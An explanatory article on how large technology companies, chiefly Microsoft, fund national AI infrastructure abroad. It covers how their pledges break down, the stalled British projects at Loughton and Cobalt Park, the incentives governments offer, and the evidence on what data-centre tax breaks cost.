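# Corporate investment in national AI infrastructure, the dependence it creates, and the caution of public AI funding

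## What is national AI infrastructure, and who pays for it?

National AI infrastructure is the equipment and software that a country's companies, public bodies and citizens need to use artificial intelligence. It includes power supplies, specialised chips, the data centres that house the chips, and the programs that run on them. Outside the United States and China, a few large American technology companies pay for much of it. Most governments welcome their money, but some have started to worry about relying on it.

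Japan is a typical case. On 3 April 2026 Microsoft said it would invest $10 billion (about ¥1.6 trillion) in the country between 2026 and 2029. *Microsoft to Invest Record 10 B. Dlrs in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026) describes this as the company's largest financial commitment there. Microsoft will spend part of the money on expanding its own data centres in Japan. It also announced that two Japanese companies, SoftBank and the cloud provider Sakura Internet, would offer their AI chips to customers through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, while the customers' data stay in Japan. Sakura's president, however, said the company was still "exploring the potential" of such an offer. Microsoft will exchange intelligence on cyberattacks with Japan's National Cybersecurity Office. It will also work with five Japanese technology companies to train one million engineers and developers by 2030 in the use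 of Azure and other Microsoft products. A grant programme for Japanese researchers is worth $1 million, far less than the overall investment.

Microsoft will own the data centres it builds in Japan and charge customers for using them, but the Japanese state does not have to raise the capital. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi praised the plan, singling out the use of Japanese-run chips as a way of safeguarding "data sovereignty".

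### The AI stack

An AI service depends on several layers of technology, which people in the industry call the AI stack. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) count ten layers in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, including data, skills and regulation. Their report comes from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, think tanks to which Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate. Six of the ten layers are enough to trace the funding: energy, chips, data centres, cloud software, models and applications.

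Energy comes first because nothing else works without it. A large data centre draws around 100 megawatts, and the largest planned sites will draw several gigawatts, each roughly the output of a nuclear power plant. Companies care less about the price of electricity than about how soon they can get it. In *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. For a site in the United States, a one-year delay cost about $550 million over the life of the project, while a doubling of electricity prices cost $441 million. They estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The model rests on assumptions they call contestable, so the order of the countries is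 more reliable than the exact sums.

The most important chips for AI are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations at once. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them. Tanner and colleagues report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips. TSMC needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Three firms, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processors. No country, including the United States, controls all of this layer.

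A data centre consists of a building, its cooling and electrical equipment, and racks of servers. IT equipment accounts for about 80% of the capital cost, according to Bank of America research that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, and its price is much the same everywhere. So when a company spends a billion dollars on a data centre in India or Australia, about $800 million goes on IT equipment, much of it imported. Operators replace chips and servers every three to six years, so the host country will need someone to pay most of the data centre's cost again within a decade.

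Cloud software lets customers rent computing power by the hour instead of buying machines, and it handles their storage, security and billing. The companies that run cloud data centres worldwide, chiefly Microsoft, Amazon and Google, are called hyperscalers. American companies hold about 70% of the European cloud market.

The next layer above the cloud software is the models, the trained systems that produce text, images or computer code. Some, such as OpenAI's GPT series, are available to customers only as a service run by the developer or a cloud company. Others are open-weight, which means anyone can download the model's parameters and run it without asking its maker each time.

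Applications are the layer people see. Thailand's Office of the Council of State, for example, has a program that compares Thai legal documents with the standards of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that Thailand hopes to join. Microsoft helped develop it on Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models. The legal texts and users are Thai, but the model comes from OpenAI and the cloud from Microsoft, both American companies. Such arrangements are common, so saying that a country "has" AI is unclear without specifying which layers it has.

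### Training and inference

The industry uses the word "compute" for chips, servers and electricity together. Compute is needed for both training and inference. Training builds a model from data, and for frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, it takes enormous numbers of chips working together. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time somebody asks a chatbot a question.

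Training and inference favour different places. A developer can train a model wherever it finds enough power and then use it anywhere. Very few sites are big enough for frontier training. Phillips-Robins and colleagues regard 100 megawatts as large but no longer sufficient, and by December 2025 OpenAI's data centre at Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips on more than 200 megawatts. Inference can run at many smaller sites, and answers arrive sooner when the site is near the user.

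In November 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, defended building data centres abroad after US President Donald Trump threatened penalties on companies that do so. Prokerala's *Microsoft defends overseas data centres after Trump threatens penalties* reports that Smith distinguished the facilities that train the most advanced models from those that provide everyday cloud services, and argued that the everyday services have to operate close to their customers.

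The effect on the host country depends heavily on whether its data centres run existing models or develop new ones. In the United Arab Emirates, Microsoft uses its chips to give customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source providers and Microsoft itself. This use, called inference, provides fast and plentiful AI services but gives the country no say over how the models are built. A frontier model that runs locally will also fall behind unless its maker keeps supplying updates. The Japanese plan, as described, goes somewhat further, because Microsoft presents the SoftBank and Sakura chips as a foundation for developing Japanese language models in Japan.

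### Location, ownership and law

Announcements of national AI investments tend to conflate where a data centre is, who owns it and whose law applies to it, even though these can involve three different countries.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a state with data centres on its soil can tax and inspect them, set rules about where data must stay, and press the operator to work with local partners. It can do little of this to a company that serves its citizens from another continent. But they add that "it still matters who owns it". The owner decides when to upgrade the equipment, what to charge and, when capacity runs short, which customers to serve first.

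More than one state's law can apply to the same machine. Microsoft's chips in the United Arab Emirates, for example, are in Emirati data centres, but an American company operates them, and Microsoft needed export licences from the US Department of Commerce to bring them into the country. Licences granted before 2025 allowed Microsoft to build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips there, and a further set in September 2025 allowed 60,400 more. Both sets of licences carried security conditions. Microsoft and its Emirati partner G42 have also bound themselves to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, export controls and customer checks. The US government therefore partly decides how many advanced chips these data centres have.

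Canada faces the same issue as a customer. Microsoft says its Canadian data centres are fully subject to Canadian law. In the same statement, it promises to fight any order to suspend its operations in Canada, in court if necessary, and to challenge government demands for Canadian customers' data wherever it has legal grounds. The promise has some value, but it also implies that a state other than Canada could order Microsoft to suspend those operations. Tanner and colleagues list the reach of American jurisdiction over cloud companies among the reasons governments want alternatives.

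Mixed arrangements are also possible. A Sakura chip rented through Azure would be in Japan and owned by a Japanese company, but the customer would reach it through an American company's software. Whether that counts as "sovereign" depends on which kind of control the word refers to.

### The investors

Hyperscalers are the largest investors. They build data centres to rent out computing power, and they want customers who will stay for years, such as ministries and large national companies. Meta spends on a similar scale, but mainly for its own services.

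A newer group of companies specialises in renting out AI chips. CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale are the best known, and their customers include hyperscalers. *Microsoft Bets on Australia's National AI Plan With $18 Billion Spend* (Curry, 2026) notes that Microsoft has turned to all three for extra capacity. A public body that signs a contract with Microsoft may therefore be using machines owned by another company.

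Model developers invest because they need compute and want users. OpenAI, the main example, has Stargate projects in Texas and the United Arab Emirates and usually relies on partners to build and run the sites. Nvidia, the leading chip maker, earns money from a new data centre whoever owns it, and has also invested in some of its customers, including CoreWeave.

The sums are very large. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, an analyst's tally of company forecasts, puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. In January the same companies' forecasts came to about $640 billion. The 2026 total is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*,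 adds SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, and arrives at a maximum of $828 billion:

| Company | Expected capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX | up to $88 billion |

For comparison, the United States will spend roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year. Not all of the companies' spending is for AI. Amazon, for instance, says only that most of its $220 billion will go to its cloud business. In the third quarter of 2026, every company in the table except Microsoft spent more on buildings and equipment than its operations brought in, so lenders and shareholders now pay for part of this spending.

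Most of this building takes place in the United States, which in 2025 hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute, compared with less than 5% in the European Union. Investment in other countries comes largely through pledges, in which a company announces a sum that no enforceable contract yet obliges it to spend. Microsoft has made several such pledges in quick succession.

| Country | Amount | Period | What the sum covers |
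|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $10 billion | 2026–2029 | AI infrastructure, cybersecurity, training |
| India | $17.5 billion | 2026–2029 | Cloud and AI infrastructure, skills, running costs |
| Canada | C$19 billion ($13.7 billion) | 2023–2027 | Digital and AI infrastructure, including earlier spending |
| Australia | A$25 billion ($18 billion) | to the end of 2029 | Capital and running costs |
| United Arab Emirates | $15.2 billion | 2023–2029 | Data centres, running costs and a $1.5 billion stake in G42 |
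| Thailand | more than $1 billion | 2026–2028 | Cloud and AI infrastructure, running costs |

The amounts are Microsoft's own, apart from the conversion of the Canadian sum, which comes from TahawulTech's *Microsoft makes multi-year investments in India and Canada*. Microsoft's Indian pledge is on top of an earlier $3 billion, whereas the Canadian and Emirati totals start in 2023 and include money already spent. The Australian pledge is the only one of the six that Microsoft says is based on a memorandum of understanding with the national government. In September 2026 the company added a regional plan, which Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026) puts at more than $10 billion by 2030 across the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait. That figure presumably overlaps with the Emirati row, so adding the two together would be a mistake.

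Even at face value, the six pledges total about $75 billion over up to seven years, less than half of what Microsoft expects to invest worldwide in 2026 alone. Japan's share is $2.5 billion a year, or about 1.5% of that 2026 total. It is Microsoft's largest commitment to Japan so far, but the company could move the money elsewhere without changing its overall plans much.

Public spending looks small beside these budgets. China, whose government has backed the industry more heavily than most, has put more than $150 billion into its AI supply chain since 2014, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Amazon alone will spend more than that in 2026. But a lack of public money cannot be the whole explanation. Japan has committed ¥60 trillion over five years to all science and technology, more than 35 times Microsoft's pledge, yet Microsoft observes that many Japanese researchers still lack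 the computing resources they need.

How does corporate money on this scale affect a government's freedom to choose its own policies and suppliers? And why don't governments pay for more of the infrastructure themselves, when public money could buy some of the same chips and data centres?

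## What do companies commit when they announce billions for a country?

Part of an announced investment usually buys equipment, and part pays ordinary running costs. Part may buy shares in a local company, and some of the money has often been spent before the announcement. Most companies publish only the total, but Microsoft published a breakdown of its $15.2 billion for the United Arab Emirates. In the same post, it complained of the industry's "rhetorical race to announce ever larger, sky-high numbers".

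### The Emirati investment, item by item

Microsoft breaks the amount down by purpose and period. The figures are rounded, and the totals in the last column are their sums.

| Item | 2023–2025 | 2026–2029 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in G42 | $1.5 billion | none listed | $1.5 billion |
| Capital spending on data centres | $4.6 billion | $5.5 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Local running costs and cost of goods sold | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion | $3.6 billion |
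| All items | $7.3 billion | $7.9 billion | $15.2 billion |

When Microsoft published the breakdown in late 2025, it had already spent or was about to spend nearly half of the announced total. The new part was $7.9 billion over four years.

The $1.5 billion for G42 went to an Emirati company, but in exchange Microsoft received shares that it can hold or sell. Nothing in the breakdown requires G42 to spend the money in the UAE.

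Capital spending makes up two-thirds of the total. Microsoft says how many chips it may bring into the country but not what they cost. If IT equipment takes the 80% share given earlier, roughly $8 billion pays for chips, servers and networking equipment, nearly all of it imported. That leaves about $2 billion for buildings, cooling and electrical systems, and some of that will go to foreign suppliers too. This estimate is rough because Microsoft's figure covers ordinary cloud data centres as well as those for AI.

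The running costs are the part most likely to stay in the Emirati economy. They include wages and the "cost of goods sold", which is the direct cost of providing what a company sells, such as electricity and maintenance for a cloud company. Microsoft has almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the country, and nearly 100 of the employees are engineers.

Running costs and buildings together come to about $5.6 billion over seven years, a little over a third of the $15.2 billion announced. Emirati workers and suppliers will earn at most that much from the investment. More than half of the total goes to equipment makers abroad.

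Imported chips are still valuable to the host country, and as in Japan, it did not have to raise the capital for them. By Microsoft's own count, 59.4% of the UAE's population uses generative AI, the highest share in the world, and the company says it has difficulty keeping up with demand there.

The mix of capital spending and running costs differs between countries, even within the same company. In September 2025 Microsoft announced $30 billion for the United Kingdom between 2025 and 2028. Half is capital spending, and the other half supports "ongoing operations", including its existing workforce of 6,000 people. Running costs are therefore half of the British total, compared with about a quarter of the Emirati one. Microsoft would have had to pay many of these costs anyway to stay in business in Britain, so the $15 billion of capital spending is a better measure of what it promised to add.

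### Pledged, contracted and spent

Even the capital spending may never happen, because a company can drop a pledge without breaking any agreement. A contract is firmer, but it is usually between two companies, such as a data centre's builder and its main customer, so the government cannot enforce it. Only money already spent is certain, and a company can still stop before the building is finished.

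Some announcements are weaker than pledges. OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) that it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. Offtake means buying what a project produces, so OpenAI had agreed only to consider becoming a customer. Many people took this as a promise to put 8,000 chips in Britain.

The outcomes of such announcements are best documented in Britain, where governments promoted them heavily and journalists then visited the sites.

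### The British record

In May 2024 CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, said it would invest £1 billion in the United Kingdom. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, said in the company's press release (CoreWeave, 2024) that the investment would bring "two new data centres to our shores". CoreWeave kept to its timetable, but it installed its chips in two other companies' existing data centres instead of building new ones. Capacity's *CoreWeave's £1bn UK investment expands with new data centre* reports that the first site began operating in October 2024 at Digital Realty's data centre in Crawley, and the second that December at Global Switch's in London's Docklands.

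This got chips to British users quickly but brought the country less building work and fewer jobs than Donelan's words suggested. CoreWeave planned to employ about 30 people at its new European headquarters in London, according to SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave to open two UK data centers as part of £1B investment* (2024).

The next round came in January 2025, when a new government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan. The UK government announced in *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025) that three companies had "committed" £14 billion. More than £12 billion of this came from Vantage Data Centres, and Sifted noted that the government gave no time frame for it. Nscale, a British start-up, pledged $2.5 billion over three years. It had raised $155 million from investors the month before, about a sixteenth of its pledge.

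The government also said that Nscale had signed a contract to build the country's largest "sovereign" AI data centre in Loughton, Essex, by 2026. Nscale's own wording was more careful. Alsop (2025) reported in *AI hyperscaler, Nscale, to invest $2.5 billion* that the company "plans to invest" the money and had bought the Loughton site.

#### The £31 billion of September 2025

The largest announcement came with President Trump's state visit in September 2025. The UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* put the total at £31 billion and described the money as "injected into the UK today". In fact, the companies had promised to spend it over several years. The sums in the government's list add up to just over £31 billion:

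| Company | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion | AI infrastructure and ongoing operations |
| Google | £5 billion | Capital spending, research and engineering over two years |
| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion | AI data centre capacity and operations |
| Salesforce | £1.4 billion | Its British business until 2030 |
| AI Pathfinder | over £1 billion | Compute, starting in Northamptonshire |
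| BlackRock | £500 million | Data centres |
| Scale AI | £39 million | Expansion of its European headquarters over two years |

Microsoft's pledge is about 70% of the £31 billion total. Half of that pledge is for ongoing operations, so about £11 billion, more than a third of the total, is the cost of running Microsoft's British business.

Nscale would build and own a data centre in Loughton for a supercomputer with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips, and Microsoft would be its main tenant. The data centre was planned to open in early 2027 with a capacity of 50 megawatts and room to grow to 90, according to *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026). Nscale had already announced the site in January. Microsoft now counted the supercomputer towards its $30 billion, and Nvidia included the chips in its own figure for Britain, as Fortune (2025) reported. Adding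 up the companies' announcements would therefore count some of the same machines two or three times.

The other prominent project was Stargate UK, a partnership of OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale. OpenAI presented it as part of OpenAI for Countries, its programme for governments that want their own AI capacity. Its main site was to be Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, in an area the government had just named an AI Growth Zone. The government listed no sum for Stargate UK, though ministers made it one of the centrepieces of the visit.

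#### What journalists found in 2026

In March 2026 *Guardian* reporter Aisha Down visited the site in Loughton and found a working scaffolding yard, with no sign of data centre construction. Land records still listed another company as the owner. The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026) summarises this investigation and a later one by the same newspaper.

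The *Guardian* also found that a government press release had described a £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale that did not exist. The sum is presumably Nscale's $2.5 billion converted to pounds. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology admitted that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". The government had relied on the companies' own reports for the £14 billion in its action plan.

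Whether the department checked that a contract existed matters more than the state of one site in Essex, because construction delays are common and Nscale could have recovered from one. If the department did not check, its totals show only what companies had said they would do.

OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026, blaming the price of industrial electricity in Britain and unsettled rules on AI and copyright. It said it would continue to explore the project when "regulation and the cost of energy enable long-term infrastructure investment". When it paused the project, nobody had applied for planning permission or begun construction at Cobalt Park.

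A member of parliament then asked what the government would do to prevent further withdrawals. In a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, said that "decisions on investment are a matter for private companies". He added that the government was focusing on creating the right conditions for investment and was still working with OpenAI. This was legally correct, since OpenAI had broken no promise to the state, but it gave the government a much more modest role than ministers had described in September.

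In July the *Guardian* reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited Cobalt Park before announcing the project. OpenAI might reasonably have left the inspection to Nscale, which would have supplied the capacity at the site with OpenAI as a customer. The missing planning applications are stronger evidence that the project had barely started, because the partners had talked about running the first chips there by the end of March 2026.

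#### Microsoft leaves Loughton

On 18 October 2026 the *Telegraph* reported that Microsoft had withdrawn from Loughton. Microsoft confirmed this the next day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). Nscale had expected electricity at the site by the end of 2026, but grid officials had since told it to wait until the 2030s.

Microsoft said its decision to pull out of Nscale's Loughton data centre "relates to a single site" and that it remained committed to their partnership. Nscale blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue", which it said did not affect its other contracts. It still intends to build at Loughton and is looking for other sources of power. If it succeeds, the data centre will create 250 permanent jobs, according to *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026). The £2 billion investment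 works out at £8 million per job.

Both companies can fairly say that their wider business is intact. A person familiar with the matter told AFP that Loughton was only a small part of Microsoft's agreements with Nscale, which are worth $44 billion up to 2033. The two companies are still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States. This is little comfort to Britain, because Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had called Loughton the country's largest sovereign AI data centre. It lost its main customer because of an American company's decision about one site among many.

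Loughton had also gone further than a pledge. Microsoft had agreed with Nscale to lease capacity there, and it was still able to leave.

### Why companies withdraw

OpenAI's first complaint was the price of power. Industrial electricity costs roughly four times as much in Britain as in the United States, Norway, Sweden or Finland, according to The Next Web. In the cost model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a year's delay costs more than a doubling of the electricity price. But if costs rise in proportion, a fourfold price would add about $1.3 billion over the life of a 100-megawatt American site, as much as a delay of more than two years. OpenAI's complaint is therefore plausible, but British electricity was already expensive when the company announced the project in September 2025.

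Microsoft has not explained its exit, but delay is the more likely reason. The delay, from the end of 2026 into the 2030s, would be at least three years. Operators replace chips so often that the processors planned for Loughton would have been nearly due for replacement before anyone could switch them on.

The rush to announce data centres has contributed to British grid delays. Ingham reports that the capacity grid companies had contracted to supply to new users rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025. Data centres accounted for at least 80 gigawatts, equivalent to 1,600 sites the size of Loughton. Developers will never build some of these projects, but each one holds a place in the queue, and projects that are ready may have to wait behind it.

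In July 2026 the energy regulator, Ofgem, proposed a fee to discourage this. Developers of large data centres would pay between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection. They would get the money back once the site had power and lose it if they left the queue early. A 50-megawatt project would require between £12 million and £36 million. That is less than 2% of the £2 billion planned for Loughton, but it could put off a developer with no customer or financing.

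The government had tried to deal with both price and delay. Material on the UK Parliament website lists priority grid connections for AI Growth Zones, cheaper electricity for data centres in some places, and planning reform. OpenAI paused the Cobalt Park project even though the site was in one of these zones.

Regulation is harder to assess as a reason. The copyright dispute is mainly about whether developers may train models on protected works without permission. OpenAI planned to use Stargate UK to run its existing models on British soil for customers such as banks and public services. Copyright rules could still affect what OpenAI can sell in Britain, but they do not obviously make Cobalt Park a worse place for chips. OpenAI may have mentioned the rules partly because it wanted them to change.

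#### Financing

Companies can also run short of money. Nscale, CoreWeave and similar companies, often called neoclouds, borrow heavily to buy the chips they rent out. In the first half of 2026 Nscale lost $1 billion on revenue of $140.6 million, Ingham reports, citing the prospectus for its planned share sale in New York. Microsoft and the AI developer Anthropic account for about 85% of the value of its contracts. If either left, Nscale would struggle to finish what it has promised elsewhere.

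Investors had become nervous about such companies by October 2026. Dina (2026), in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO*, reports that CoreWeave's shares fell by 25% in the week before the news about Loughton, their worst week since the previous November. Firmus, an Australian company in the same business, dropped its plan to go public because too few investors were interested. Nscale was hoping to raise up to $3 billion that month. It was also behind schedule in Norway, where its main site was six months late and had 6.4 of a planned 30 megawatts running.

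Microsoft's decision probably had nothing to do with the fall in share prices, since the company could still pay for construction from its own operations. But the episode is a reason to doubt that private investors will always take risks that public funders avoid. A neocloud depends on lenders and shareholders, so when they become cautious it has to slow down, whatever it has told a government.

The largest companies, by contrast, raised their 2026 spending plans during the year. They accept a very large risk on AI as a whole but avoid risk at any particular site. Nscale did the same on a smaller scale when it put €695 million into Portugal, to supply 66,000 Nvidia chips for a Microsoft data centre campus in Sines, while its British projects stalled. A country with expensive power and long waits for grid connections can therefore lose its projects even during a boom.

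### What did get built

Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, about ten kilometres from Loughton, in September 2025, so the location alone did not prevent a project from being completed. Weinstein (2024), as head of Google's British business, had announced it 20 months earlier, in January 2024, in *Our $1 billion investment in a new UK data centre*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical American project takes 24 months from approval. Google's shorter time suggests that it had settled much of the planning before the announcement.

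Google's arrangement was also simpler than Nscale's. Google was spending its own money on a building for its own services, including Search, Maps, YouTube and its cloud business, so it did not need to sign up a tenant or sell shares first. The government announced the opening as part of Google's new £5 billion pledge, so the finished building helped to promote spending that Google had promised over the next two years.

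Microsoft's own sites have progressed further than the one it planned to rent. In an undated article that still lists Loughton among its plans, Microsoft says that new data centres in Acton, west London, and Newport, south Wales, are nearly complete. Nscale, with Nvidia and the telecoms company BT, is also installing up to 14 megawatts of AI capacity at three existing BT sites in Britain.

These are only a few cases, but in the successful ones the investor either built for its own use or put its chips into an existing building. Loughton and Cobalt Park each needed a new building, a new power supply and a customer, and the companies announced them before securing all three.

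CoreWeave's second British pledge, £1.5 billion in September 2025, includes a data centre in Scotland with a local company, DataVita. DataVita has since secured backing for a £300 million expansion of the AI Growth Zone in Lanarkshire. Part of that backing comes from the National Wealth Fund, which invests public money, according to the UK government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*.

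## How does the investment shape government policy?

The British state helped to secure private investment when the National Wealth Fund backed DataVita's expansion in Lanarkshire. Concessions like this are the most visible way corporate AI investment affects policy. Other effects are harder to see. Ministers may shape policy around what they expect investors to want, without being asked. Companies lobby, and they supply governments with advisers and analysis. The investor's home government can also use trade talks to press for changes in tax or regulation.

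There is much better evidence that investment leads to concessions than that it influences policy in other ways. A tax break usually leaves a record, but nobody lists the laws that ministers decided not to propose.

### What governments offer

Britain published its main offer in November 2025 in *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Data centres in the zones will get priority when other projects give up their place in the queue for grid connections, and grid companies will be able to reserve capacity for them at a particular connection point. From April 2027, the data centres are due to receive an electricity discount of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East of England. National planning guidance would favour them, and ministers can take planning decisions away from local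 councils. Each zone gets an account manager inside the government.

The department estimates that a 500-megawatt data centre would save up to £80 million a year on electricity and that the whole package would bring power up to five years sooner. The time is probably worth more than the money, judging by the cost of delay in the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Priority in the queue also costs the Treasury very little, because the burden falls on other projects, which wait longer. DSIT says the discounts will not raise other customers' bills. Scotland sometimes generates more wind power than the grid can carry south, and data centres that use the surplus locally save the system money.

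India has focused on tax. A foreign company that keeps servers in an Indian data centre risks creating a "permanent establishment", which would allow India to tax part of its profits. The 2026–27 budget proposed to remove that risk until 31 March 2047 for income from customers outside India, as two Indian tax lawyers explain in Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty* (2026). Sales to Indian customers would go through an Indian reseller and remain taxable. The lawyers think investors will value the certainty more than the exemption.

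In the United States, state and local governments negotiate over individual sites, sometimes without the public knowing who the investor is. Fortune (2026) reports that commissioners in Richland Parish, Louisiana, approved tax breaks in July 2024 for a company called Laidley LLC, which turned out to be an affiliate of Meta. Good Jobs First, a group that campaigns against such subsidies, estimates that an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, received a tax reduction worth $4 billion over 50 years.

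Public contracts may also reward an investor, though this is harder to prove. In October 2024 Microsoft agreed a five-year deal giving British public bodies discounted access to its cloud services and software, including its AI assistant Copilot. *The UK's AI Strategy Risks Entrenching the Power of Big Tech* (Kirkwood, 2025) treats the deal as part of an increasingly close partnership between the company and the state. But a government that already uses a supplier's software has reason to negotiate a bulk discount whether or not the supplier is building data centres.

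The British government may have had few other options. Its chief commercial officer, Andrew Forzani, told a parliamentary committee that the state had tried to favour British cloud companies, but the best placed of them, UKCloud, went bust in 2022. That left the American hyperscalers, and "we do not actually have as much leverage as we think we might", he said. Verdict contrasts this with the view of Mike Bracken, a former head of the Government Digital Service, who thinks the state could use its purchasing and lawmaking powers to set terms for suppliers but lacks the will.

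### The logic of bidding

A company with several suitable sites can let governments bid against each other. Suppose two countries want the same data centre, and the company would earn the same profit in either. Country A expects benefits worth 100 from it, counting jobs, taxes and better services, and Country B expects 80. Each raises its offer until the other gives up. B will not go above 80, so A wins by offering slightly more.

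A then keeps a benefit of about 20, and the company receives about 80 from A's taxpayers. Without any offers, the company might have chosen B, where the project is worth 20 less to the host. So the bidding can put the data centre where it is most valuable, but this adds at most 20 to the total benefit, far less than taxpayers pay the company.

The price also depends on how much the company would earn in each country. If it would earn 15 more in B, perhaps because electricity is cheaper there, A has to offer 95 and keeps only 5, whereas 65 is enough if the company would earn 15 more in A. More bidders leave the winner with less, since a third country that valued the project at 98 would push the price up to 98. If A's officials overestimated the benefit and it was really only 70, A pays 80 and ends up 10 worse off than if it had lost.

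Slattery (2025), in *Bidding for Firms*, tested this logic on about 400 subsidy deals from 2002 to 2017, treating competition between American states as an auction of this type. For each deal, she also identified the state that came second. The winner's subsidy should be just enough to make up for what the company gives up by not choosing the runner-up. Comparing deals therefore let her estimate how much companies care about taxes, skills and other features of a place, and how much each state valued winning.

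*Bidding for Firms*, her summary of the research for Microeconomic Insights, reports that states gave companies $40 billion in subsidies and gained about $13 billion in value compared with a world without them. Without the subsidies, about half the companies would have chosen somewhere else, but the combined benefit to states and companies would have been only about 4% lower. That advantage shrinks to 1.2% after subtracting what companies spend on site consultants, and it disappears quickly if states overestimate what a company will bring.

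Other economists have found that subsidies have less effect on where companies locate. Using data on the incentives that companies accepted, Kim found that companies seldom change location in response, so the incentives are mostly a transfer to them. Ferrari and Ossa (2023) estimated that abolishing existing subsidies would raise Americans' welfare only minimally. They also estimated that real income would fall by about 1.1% on average if every state offered the subsidy that suited it best given the others' offers. These results differ on how often subsidies work, but Slattery and Kim agree that companies capture much of the money.

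The model fits AI investment imperfectly. Most of Slattery's examples are factories, and a company usually needs only one new factory, so one state wins and the rest lose. Microsoft, by contrast, made large pledges to six countries within about a year. When electricity is scarcer than capital, companies also have to compete for sites, and a government with spare power should be able to give away much less than 80. Britain lacked spare power at Loughton, where no plausible tax break would have made up for waiting until the 2030s for a grid connection.

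### What tax breaks for data centres have cost

American states have the longest record of tax breaks for data centres. Most of them exempt servers, cooling systems and similar equipment from sales tax, typically for any data centre above a certain size. Because operators keep buying new servers, and AI servers are expensive, the cost has grown far beyond what legislators expected. Bloomberg Government gives figures for four states:

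| State | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | about $100 million a year (forecast) | $1.6 billion (fiscal year 2025) |
| Texas | $130 million (forecast) | over $1 billion (fiscal year 2025) |
| Georgia | $10 million (2020) | $625 million |
| Illinois | $10 million (first year) | $370 million (fourth year) |

Estimates of lost state revenue are uncertain. A state audit puts Georgia's loss at $474 million in fiscal year 2025, while Good Jobs First counts Georgia among three states losing at least $1 billion a year, according to News From The States. Fourteen states do not disclose their losses.

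The Georgia audit is the most useful of these studies because it estimates how many data centres the state would have had without the tax exemption. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts, 2025), which summarises work by University of Georgia researchers, concludes that 70% would exist anyway. The state therefore gave up tax on ten data centres for every three that the exemption attracted.

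Those three in ten supported 8,505 jobs in construction and 1,641 in running the data centres. The extra activity brought in $41.5 million of state tax, or about nine cents for each dollar given up. The net cost was $42,646 per job for the year. But construction jobs end once the data centres are built, and if only the operating jobs are counted, the net cost rises to about $264,000 per job.

Supporters of the exemption can cite the same audit, which estimates that the data centres attributable to the tax break added almost $1.3 billion to the state's economy, well above the revenue forgone. This overstates the gain to some extent, because many of the builders and electricians would have found other work. Local councils also benefited, collecting $27.8 million of the $33.6 million in property tax that a typical three-building complex near Atlanta would owe before the councils' own concessions.

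Virginia, the largest data centre market in the world, has had similar results. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a review for the state legislature, reports that a data centre of 250,000 square feet needs about 1,500 workers at the height of construction but only about 50 afterwards, half of them contractors. The review attributes 74,000 jobs in Virginia to the industry, mostly from construction, and found that data centres supplied up to 31% of local revenue in the five places with mature markets. According to CRE Daily's *Data Centers Trigger Billions In Tax Incentives*, the state recovers 48 cents for each dollar of sales tax it gives up. This is still a loss, but Georgia recovers only nine cents, and most of Virginia's other sales-tax incentives also return less. Much of the difference between such estimates comes from how many data centres each study attributes to the tax break.

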